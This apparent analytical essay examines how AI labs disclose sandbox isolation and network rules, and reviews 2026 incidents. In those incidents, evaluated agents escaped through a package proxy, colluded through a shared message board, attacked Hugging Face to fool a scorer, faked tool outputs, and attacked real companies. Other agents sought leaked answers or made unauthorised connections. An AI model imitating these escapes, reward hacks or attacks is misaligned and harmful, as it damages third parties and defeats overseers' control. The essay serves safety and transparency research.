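| Number of runs | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one pass through SWE-bench Verified) | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
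| 32,800 (OpenAI's HumanEval run in 2021) | 28% | 3.2% | 0.33% |
| 3.13 million (Amazon's two weeks) | Over 99.99% | 95.6% | 26.9% |

An action so rare that it appears in almost no evaluations is close to certain to occur during two weeks of training. If only half of Amazon's sandboxes ran an agent and the rest tested finished patches, the middle figure in the bottom row would fall only to 79%.

In real training runs, attempts aren't independent and p doesn't stay fixed. If an unintended action raises the reward, training makes it more common. Attempts also share environments (each of Amazon's runs used between 24 and 88 task images), so a flaw in one image could produce the same action hundreds of times. For a given average p, this clustering makes a run somewhat less likely to include any unintended actions, but raises the expected number in runs that do.

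By the same arithmetic, a team that sees no events in 1,000 runs can be 95% confident only that the chance of an event in each run is below about 3 in 1,000, since 0.997^1000 is roughly 0.05. At that rate, 3.13 million runs would produce more than 9,000 events.

### Scale appears more often than network policy

Moonshot AI's report on its open-weight model, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the sandboxes for coding tasks in two sentences. The sandboxes run on Kubernetes "for scalability and security", and the system supports more than 10,000 of them at once. Kubernetes works with several kinds of kernel boundary, so readers can infer even less about isolation from its name than from Docker's.

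Prime Intellect gives a fuller account in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), mostly about speed. With an ordinary Kubernetes design, the delay per command rose to 2.5 seconds when thousands of sandboxes were running, so the company built a faster route. A short passage on security mentions gVisor and "configurable network policies" without specifying which policies were set. Another training environment, used for web research, has a tool that opens any address the model supplies. A rule for the code sandboxes would not cover this tool, as with Inspect's search tool.

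Alibaba's report on its ROME model, *Let It Flow* (2025), likewise describes a system that can restrict each sandbox's network access, but does not specify the restrictions. DeepSeek's separate paper on its sandboxes, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), describes the platform used for training and evaluation from DeepSeek V3.2 to V4.1.

| Report | Isolation technology | Number of sandboxes | Network policy | Monitoring of agents |
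|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Kubernetes; kernel boundary not given | Supports over 10,000 at once | Not given with the sandboxes | Not given with the sandboxes |
| *INTELLECT-3* | Containers under gVisor | Over 4,000 at once for coding | "Configurable"; setting not given | Not given with the sandboxes |
| *Let It Flow* | Docker images; kernel boundary not given | Scales to "tens of thousands" at once | Rules for each sandbox; contents not given | A cloud firewall, later matched with agents' logs |
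| Huang and colleagues | Containers, lightweight or full virtual machines, depending on the task | About 380,000 at once and 3 million a day, in one unit of the platform | An allowlist for each task | Kinds of misbehaviour, without counts |
| Yan and colleagues | Ordinary containers | 11,858 at peak; 3.13 million in two weeks | Outbound traffic blocked by default for programming tasks | No logs of requests to the sandboxes |

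All five reports give a figure for the number of sandboxes. Four mention network controls, but only two describe the rule in force. Those two are papers about sandbox systems, whose readers would expect that detail, and the other three are reports on models. The sample is small and excludes reports that don't mention sandboxes, but these five clearly give scale more consistently than network rules. A later model report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), puts demand at "millions of concurrent sandbox instances", though it also lists containing the misbehaviour of capable agents among the main bottlenecks.

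Most of the reported numbers are the wrong kind for judging risk. The formula requires the total number of runs, but "supports over 10,000 at once" is a capacity. Only the DeepSeek and Amazon papers come close to giving that total.

Authors who explain a network rule usually cite the reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026), on training coding agents, describes network restrictions controlled by a privileged process that the agent can't modify. It gives their purpose as "reward integrity", and the same passage explains that the sandbox hides the project's later history. Yan and colleagues found that 15 of 500 correct reference patches in SWE-bench Verified received different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound access. Training with the wrong setting would therefore penalize a model for correct code.

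*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes Docker containers in which models can run any command and "access network resources". It says the containers enable "safe execution" because they are isolated from the host. That isolation protects the researchers' machine, but not anyone the containers can contact over the network.

### Two systems under pressure

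Yan and colleagues are unusually frank about their sandboxes' weaknesses. Model-written code runs with full administrator rights inside containers that share the host's kernel, and they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the same machine. They say they didn't choose lightweight virtual machines, which would isolate the code better, because these need either dedicated hardware or support for running one virtual machine inside another. gVisor would also have strengthened isolation, but it would have complicated network control because it only partly supports the packet filter that enforces their network rule.

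They also tested the network rule. In one live check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the rule behind the label. Readers could have checked the label in the configuration files, but they would have wrongly concluded that the sandboxes had no outbound access. The software now refuses the label unless it also installs the rule, and before grading, a probe inside the sandbox compares outbound access with the declared setting.

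The default in the table was also adopted after some of the runs counted in the total beside it. Only two of the four groups of runs that produced the 3.13 million sandboxes had the outbound block on every sandbox, so the paper's current policy does not describe all of the earlier runs.

DeepSeek's paper reports that some agents looked for leftover answers in the platform's files and logs. Others searched outside the sandbox for existing solutions, for instance by installing newer releases of packages, much as o3 had in CAISI's tests. After the team restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the file system badly enough to shut it down. Agents also caused trouble by accident. One crashed a kernel with an overly broad file search, and another filled tens of gigabytes of storage with repeated output.

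Huang and colleagues responded with tighter file controls and with allowlists that can change between stages of a task. They say that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, and their examples support this. They don't report how many runs were affected, so with 3 million sandboxes a day, "an agent attempted" could mean one event or several thousand. Their experiments measure speed and memory, not whether the access controls work.

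### ROME: an incident inside a paper about training

The ROME report is the clearest case of a training paper disclosing unauthorised activity by the model being trained. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. The team first treated it as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had made unauthorised network connections and diverted computing power to purposes unrelated to its tasks. It had not been prompted to do this, and its tasks did not require it.

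The developers changed the training data. They gathered the logs, sorted the problems into safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness, and collected or wrote scenarios for each. They also built a system that plants security hazards in otherwise normal tasks, and produced examples of an agent completing such tasks safely, for use in later training. They don't mention a change to the sandbox or its network rules in the section describing the incident.

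This account appears on the fifteenth page, in section 3.1.4, "Safety-Aligned Data Composition", as the reason for adding a category of training data. The abstract refers only to data with "built-in verification of safety, security, and validity". Section 2.3, which describes the sandbox system, presents its network restrictions as a way to limit the harm from misbehaving agents. It does not mention that agents had misbehaved, which is the most important evidence about the sandboxes.

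It is unclear from the account whether the rules allowed the traffic, were switched off for those runs, or failed. The developers say they performed a statistical analysis, but they don't give the number of episodes. The matching timestamps are good evidence that the agent was responsible. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but supporting that claim would require a comparison with the same model before that training, which the section doesn't include.

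A firewall outside the sandbox detected the activity while checking the servers' traffic, and the training curves had shown no sign of it. Among these reports, only ROME's traces an alarm back to particular actions by the model. The team could do this only because it had kept records of both the alarms and the model's actions.

### Anthropic's review of its training environments

Companies that don't publish their training methods have disclosed less about sandboxes but, lately, more about process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that by spring the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. The company had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide that reasoning. In April it froze all changes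 to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

The 10% is mainly a finding about task quality. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the problems, if any, involved network access, or how many environments there were in total. It admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the true share of faulty environments could be higher.

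Task quality may still affect containment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit for undeserved rewards. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not do so to the same degree. This suggests that broken rewards are a safety problem as well as a measurement problem. But all the environments in the experiment were faulty, so it can't show how much damage would result if only 10% were.

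After the July incidents, in which Claude models entered real systems during evaluations, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment, and the design is meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments remained paused. As part of a separate security effort that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but it doesn't list the exceptions.

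OpenAI made a similar admission that month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), writing that its monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and extended the monitoring. It estimated that the extended monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the runs being monitored. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged a later breach in 15 minutes, but automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

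In October, OpenAI described its use of offline environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a stored version of the web. WebGPT had trained on the live web five years earlier.

### Secrecy and security as reasons for silence

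Commercial secrecy explains some of the gaps. A company's collection of training tasks is valuable, and competitors would learn its size from the total behind Anthropic's 10%. But secrecy doesn't explain well why some reports describe their infrastructure at length and leave out the network rule. DeepSeek published its number of machines, and Amazon estimated what its sandboxes cost relative to its GPUs. Both are surely more useful to a rival than knowing that a sandbox could contact a package index.

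The security argument for withholding details is stronger for some than for others. Exact firewall rules, software versions and unrepaired flaws could help an attacker, and perhaps a future model that had read the report. A sentence such as "All outbound traffic was blocked except to a package mirror" would not help either very much. An agent inside the sandbox can discover this by trying, but readers don't learn it if the report leaves it out. Amazon's paper gives far more detail than that, including weaknesses that remain.

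ROME's developers mention "clear legal and reputational exposure" from what their agent did, and a company with logs of similar incidents may well prefer not to publish them. Papers probably leave out the ordinary network setting, though, because nobody thought it belonged there. Engineers had to work out how to run 10,000 sandboxes, so they wrote about that. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that keeps such documents will already have written down its network policy, and could publish it in a sentence.

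## July to November 2026: evaluations whose isolation failed or was misdescribed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The company couldn't tell whose agent it was and, as quoted by Willison, described the language model as "still not known". Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and had been taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests in which they were told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

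OpenAI's sandbox had a barrier, which its agents broke through. The machines in Anthropic's tests were open to the internet, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this. In early July, an author could have sincerely written that the agents in either test were cut off from the open internet.

### The package proxy was the way out

OpenAI (2026) published its first account, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, on 21 July. It wrote that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment", where models can use the network only to install packages through a proxy. The benchmark was ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a known software flaw and must build a working attack on a practice target. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that normally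 block dangerous hacking, to measure the most its models could do.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says a "container-as-a-service" system gave each training or evaluation run its own container. OpenAI set the network rules separately, and they varied by dataset or workload. It intended some runs to have no internet access or tools, while others could install packages or browse. Packages came through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted itself. Some workloads could also get web content through a service called WebCache.

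Artifactory had its own internet access because it had to download packages before passing them on. In the spring, many workloads also shared the same Artifactory credential, so agents in separate containers could leave files there for one another without exploiting a software flaw.

The agents did need to exploit flaws to reach the internet, and they found them in Artifactory, the one exception to OpenAI's general block on outbound traffic. On 9 July one agent, which had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, tried to connect to the internet directly. The block stopped it, and the agent then got out through Artifactory.

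METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

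On 28 July OpenAI added that the environment had not given the models "direct Internet access". This is accurate, but "direct" leaves open the reader's main question, which is whether an agent could reach the internet at all.

WebCache, a controlled service for consulting the web, had a different weakness because it also let agents change websites. In late May, agents in an unrelated workload used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and put an application there. WebGPT had warned of this kind of risk in 2021.

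### ExploitGym's paper had its own network rule

Wang, Schiller and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, introduced the *ExploitGym* benchmark in May 2026. An appendix to the paper describes the network policy in one paragraph. By default, an agent could reach only Docker's internal network. A proxy also let it contact an allowlist of sites for installing Ubuntu and Python packages and for fetching the tools needed to build V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The proxy blocked everything else. The paper attributes the restrictions to security risk and "potential reward hacking through web search".

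This disclosure is better than those in most benchmark papers. It covers what the agent could reach, what enforced the limit and why the limit existed, but it doesn't name the proxy software or describe any attempt to get past it. Wang and colleagues also had other AI agents review the successful runs, but only to judge whether each had used the intended flaw.

The paragraph describes the experiments in the paper, however, and OpenAI's differed from them in ways that mattered:

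| | The ExploitGym paper | OpenAI's runs in July |
|---|---|---|
| Route to packages | A proxy with an allowlist | Artifactory |
| Effort allowed | Two hours per task in the main experiments | Up to far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow |
| Condition for success | The right flag, obtained through the intended flaw | The right flag |

As with SWE-bench, a sentence such as "we evaluated the model on ExploitGym" therefore identifies the agents' tasks but not their network access.

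The last row helps explain the attack. Once online, some agents read the paper and the benchmark's public code. They worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they believed a judge would check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

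Some tasks may also have been impossible. Wang and colleagues list unexploitable flaws among the limitations of their benchmark, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The episode somewhat supports the argument that published details can help a model that reads them. But the details that helped here were about scoring, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the paper's paragraph on network access helped the agents.

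### Warning signs from May

The earliest known file that agents left in Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file, and by 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access in late May.

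On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and this time responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it down, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known weaknesses.

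Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, which showed only that those particular requests did not work. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day, and agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That is plausible in a large company, but it means that staff had seen the problem twice and the people who decided whether to restart the tests had not learned of it. OpenAI writes in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it writes "should have".

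The blog post also states that OpenAI "had tested and validated this sandbox" before the incident, but it doesn't describe the test. Previously unknown flaws are hard to test for, which is a fair defence of the failure to keep agents off the internet, but not of the failure to prevent the first message board, which required no flaw. A test that placed a file through one container and looked for it from another would have exposed that problem.

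OpenAI had systems that monitored models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is probably more favourable than a test on an unfamiliar incident would be.

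### How OpenAI's account changed

| OpenAI on 21 July | Later accounts |
|---|---|
| The environment was "highly isolated" | Separate containers shared a proxy, and agents exchanged messages through it |
| The models moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access | Artifactory was their main route to the internet |
| One of the models was a "pre-release model" | It was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
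| The models wanted the test's solutions | According to METR, they mainly wanted to understand the scorer |
| OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" | Staff had seen parts of it in May and June, and the July alert came after Hugging Face's disclosure |

OpenAI called its first findings preliminary and posted the July corrections as dated updates above the original text, so readers can compare them. The correction about the prototype matters because companies publish system cards for models they release, but a model that stays inside the company may never have one. The public might otherwise never have learned anything about the prototype's sandbox.

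The agents' motive is still unsettled. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to find or steal solutions, whereas the blog post is closer to METR's view that they already had answers and were worried about the scorer. The remedy depends on the motive. Removing the answers from the internet would help if the agents wanted answers, but it would have done little to stop agents trying to learn how a scorer worked.

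### Anthropic's prompts and a partner's machines

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude entered the systems of real organisations. These runs made up three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations.

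The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's machines did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

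If Anthropic had written up these tests in June, it would have reported an offline evaluation, based on a prompt that ruled out internet access. Anthropic and Irregular would both have been honest. A reviewer who asked for evidence could have received the prompt, which seemed to confirm the claim.

Nobody involved knew that the machine could connect to outside systems, so good faith could not have corrected the error. The prompt reflected only what its writer believed about a machine that another company had set up. The remedy is to try an outside connection from every machine before the first run, as Amazon's engineers did when they found that six supposedly closed sandboxes were open. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks like this beforehand, or live monitoring of the logs, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

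The false statement may also have affected the experiment, because a model that has been told it is offline has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. A wrong description in a prompt can therefore influence how the model behaves towards real people's computers, while one in a paper misleads only readers.

Known intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The misconfiguration may have been more common, because Claude may have solved many exercises without using an open connection. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had one, so a reader can't tell whether the configuration was wrong for a handful of tests or for most of the ones that Irregular supplied.

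### A fourth incident and a corrected explanation

The first review had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, including a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the incident had happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. The total rose to seven runs.

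Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Less serious cases may therefore exist, and Anthropic gives no count of them.

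The scan also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that its new monitors for models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The scan did find that incident, but Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how many others it might have missed.

Anthropic published these results on 9 September and withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now accepts that it relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs.

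The new explanation rests on experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence available to them. Given clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 assigned a higher probability to real harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped on its own during its incident, which Anthropic described as an encouraging sign in its first report. When researchers restarted that model, it continued the attack more often than not.

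Opus 4.7, by contrast, was significantly less likely to proceed with the attack when there were hints that nobody had authorised it. A more accurate prompt might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7 but made little difference to another model.

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet could differ.

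In July Anthropic wrote that, in the Opus 4.7 incident, the model had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. The September overview adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

### UK AISI left the internet on deliberately

In July, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and later reported an incident from this testing.

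UK AISI had chosen an open network, so the isolation had not failed here. It could have answered the question about network policy correctly before the test began, but doing so would not have protected anyone outside. As in ARC's 2023 experiments, the people running the test have to provide that protection.

Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and promised a separate one.

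### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Outsiders can check an incident report only if the company lets them see the evidence. OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to its offices, at first for two days. After they noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. Anthropic later signed a separate agreement with METR.

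| | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms, as of September |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the incident dates |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board | "Wide-ranging access", including to transcripts |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol available, main model not | Access to the relevant models under discussion in July |
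| Staff | Nine researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Not given in the announcement |

The dates OpenAI chose exclude the training runs in May, when the agents first learned to use Artifactory in this way, and the week after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident were also out of scope, so METR could say a great deal about what the agents did and why, but it did not assess OpenAI's claim to have tested the sandbox. OpenAI retained the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and says CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings. The technical report doesn't separate what CrowdStrike checked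 from what OpenAI concluded by itself.

OpenAI had shut down the main model and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. The shutdown was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments like Anthropic's, in which researchers change the evidence and see whether the model behaves differently, so METR had to rely on what the agents had written.

There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and spent about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. METR lists the mistakes it caught and says it can't rule out that Sol misled it.

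At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool outputs that agents had faked, though METR judged all the cases it found to be small and obvious tests. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means different logs from those it gave METR, and neither organisation explains the difference. Publishing agents' logs may therefore not settle disputes, because an agent that escapes its container may be able to alter the record of what it did there.

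### Delay, objections and reasons

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest reported internet access | 26 May | January |
| When staff first noticed | Late May | 23 July |
| When it alerted those affected | 20 July | From 27 July |
| First public account | 21 July | 30 July |
| Fuller account | 26 August | 9 September |

Anthropic published a week after its first suspicion, and OpenAI about eight weeks after its own. OpenAI went public within a day of connecting its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Its delay came earlier, when staff saw a sandbox leaking and did not treat it as something to report to outsiders or even their own leadership. Anthropic's delay came before its first suspicion, during months when nobody was looking for a problem.

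Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, objects that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents and did not answer when asked about it. METR does report that the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The exact wording still matters, because Anthropic's incidents depended on a single false statement in a prompt.

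Forlini also finds OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems. More code would not have told readers much more about the sandbox. OpenAI spends several pages on how the agents broke into various systems and three paragraphs on the environment they escaped from. It says that network rules varied by workload, but doesn't list the rules or give the number of workloads under each. That list would be more useful than the break-in details to other laboratories that run similar tests, and less useful to an attacker.

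Other critics argued that OpenAI had imposed tight restrictions on the outside investigation and then taken credit for allowing independent scrutiny. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access that official bodies get after a plane crash. METR accepts part of this criticism. It writes that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes.

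OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for most of the redactions. It allowed METR to print thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning and required paraphrases for the rest. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked, but released the one in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. Anthropic's reason is easier to accept because those organisations did not choose to be involved.

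Anthropic attributes the errors in its July account to its wish to publish quickly. Speed does trade off against accuracy, but much less for some facts than for others. Both companies had to revise what they had said about their models' motives, which took weeks of analysis to study. Whether a machine could reach the internet is far simpler to establish, and Anthropic's July statement that Irregular's machines had internet access has held up.

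## Has reporting improved?

OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of their test environments in 2026, but only after agents had escaped from them. Finding out whether ordinary papers also report more than they did in 2021 would take a large sample from each year, with several people scoring the papers on the same questions. The closest available counts cover twelve benchmark papers, thirty commercial products and a hundred papers on security agents. These counts were made for other purposes, and none measures exactly what this comparison needs.

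### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository, they still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable.

One audit covered the papers behind eight agent benchmarks and four older, static ones. It gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields: the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the settings for querying the model, the cost, and the breakdown of failures. A paper's score was the unweighted average of the fields that applied to it. Papers on the agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and those on the static ones averaged 0.66. None of the agent benchmarks published an image digest, so none got full marks for its harness.

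Two of the papers show how the scoring works:

| Field | SWE-bench | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.5: number of tasks, but no release tag or grader version | 1: task counts, metrics and the formula for weighting them |
| Harness | 0: no tools, stopping rule or environment image | 0.5: prompts and turn limits, but no image digest |
| Model settings | 0.5: sampling method and one patch per task | 1: sampling method, temperature and model names |
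| Cost | 0: only the time spent on training | 0: number of calls, but no tokens or dollars |
| Failures | 0: examples without counts | 1: five named outcomes, with their shares in each environment |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The gap between the AgentBench and SWE-bench scores is probably too wide. Both papers name the same sampling method, and both leave out the software that ran the open-weight models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave SWE-bench half a mark, citing that omission, but gave AgentBench a full mark, which they flag as borderline. Marking both papers the same way would either raise SWE-bench's score to 0.30 or lower AgentBench's to 0.60.

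SWE-bench's zero for its harness is also debatable. In the 2023 paper, a model wrote a patch in one go, without tools, so the field could count as not applicable, which would make the average 0.25. The zero also excludes the Docker harness that SWE-bench's developers added in 2024.

One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass. For two papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, an error in converting the text to a web page left the auditor with only the abstract and the repository's README. This changed at least one result. In *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI tested agents on 75 past machine learning competitions. They report that their best agent used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens for one pass through the set. Token totals count as full disclosure of cost under the audit's rules, but the auditor gave MLE-bench zero for cost. Correcting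 that mark raises MLE-bench from 0.30 to 0.50 and the average for agent benchmarks to 0.40. One of the eight therefore did disclose its cost, contrary to one of the audit's main findings.

The agent benchmarks remain well behind the static ones after this correction. Leaving out the harness field, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi didn't apply to the static benchmarks, would slightly lower the agent average, to 0.36, although they suggest that the field pulls it down. The gap comes from the other fields, especially cost and the exact benchmark version. They call the work a pilot and say that a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor.

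### The audit had no field for the network

Neither the five fields nor Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template for recording a run covers network access. An agent with unrestricted internet access and an agent with no connection could therefore have identical records.

A static benchmark's score can be a poor guide to how much its paper discloses about a sandbox. MBPP has the highest score of the twelve, 0.88, although its paper doesn't say where the programs ran. HumanEval scored 0.75, but got no credit for the Codex paper's three paragraphs on gVisor and the firewall, because the environment belongs to the harness field, which isn't scored for static benchmarks. Omitting that field makes sense for a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, but HumanEval requires running programs that a model writes. Similarly, AgentBench's full mark for failures is for reporting outcomes such as running out of turns,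 not whether an agent damaged anything.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers and attributed every score of zero to an omission. But they only compared documents with a list of fields, without running anything, so they would have struggled to find a false statement. Even if the list had included a field for network access, such an audit would have given a full score to a report on Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests written while the company still believed the tests were offline.

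The missing field makes sense given that the auditors wanted to know whether two scores are comparable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the same aim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, and argue that the harness often affects a score more than the choice of model does. But network access also affects comparability, and Chan and colleagues had already asked anyone who reports an MLE-bench score to say whether the agent had internet access. They describe their own setup in some detail, including the type of cloud machine and the software that ran the containers, but don't say whether their own agents had internet access.

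### Thirty products and a hundred security papers

Documentation from companies that sell agents has a similar gap, though it is written for a different audience. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was publicly known about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. It found documentation of sandboxing or virtual machine isolation for nine, mostly developer tools and browser agents.

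The other 21 may also have run in a sandbox. The index covers only public information, and for products that run on the company's own servers it asks for details beyond the general infrastructure. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A sandbox described in an entry also may not protect every user of the product. The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a sandbox that restricts file and network access for shell commands, but users have to switch it on.

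Safety information was much scarcer than other kinds. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (eight for each agent). Across the whole index, 227 of 1,350 entries were blank, so safety entries made up 18% of the index but 59% of the blanks.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found that developers said plenty about their agents' capabilities and little about safety. However, the two editions are not comparable enough to show a trend, because the second has stricter inclusion criteria and keeps only nine of its 45 fields unaltered.

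*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) gives a larger and newer count, from a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers. Seventy reported no measure of the agent's safety or reliability. Five measured whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope, although many of the surveyed agents attack computer systems, where researchers might be expected to think about containment more than most.

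The survey counts only measurements, so a paper that describes a carefully isolated laboratory network could still be among the 95 that didn't measure scope. The survey also lists each paper's tools and environments. Of the nineteen papers that gave the agent a shell, only four are also listed as having containerised environments. The other fifteen may well have used containers that the survey's categories didn't capture, so their absence from that list is weak evidence about their sandboxes.

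### Six questions, twelve works

The six questions from the first section address containment more directly. The table below applies them to twelve works from the earlier sections. These works are well known or especially informative and were chosen to cover different periods and kinds of publication, but they are not a representative sample.

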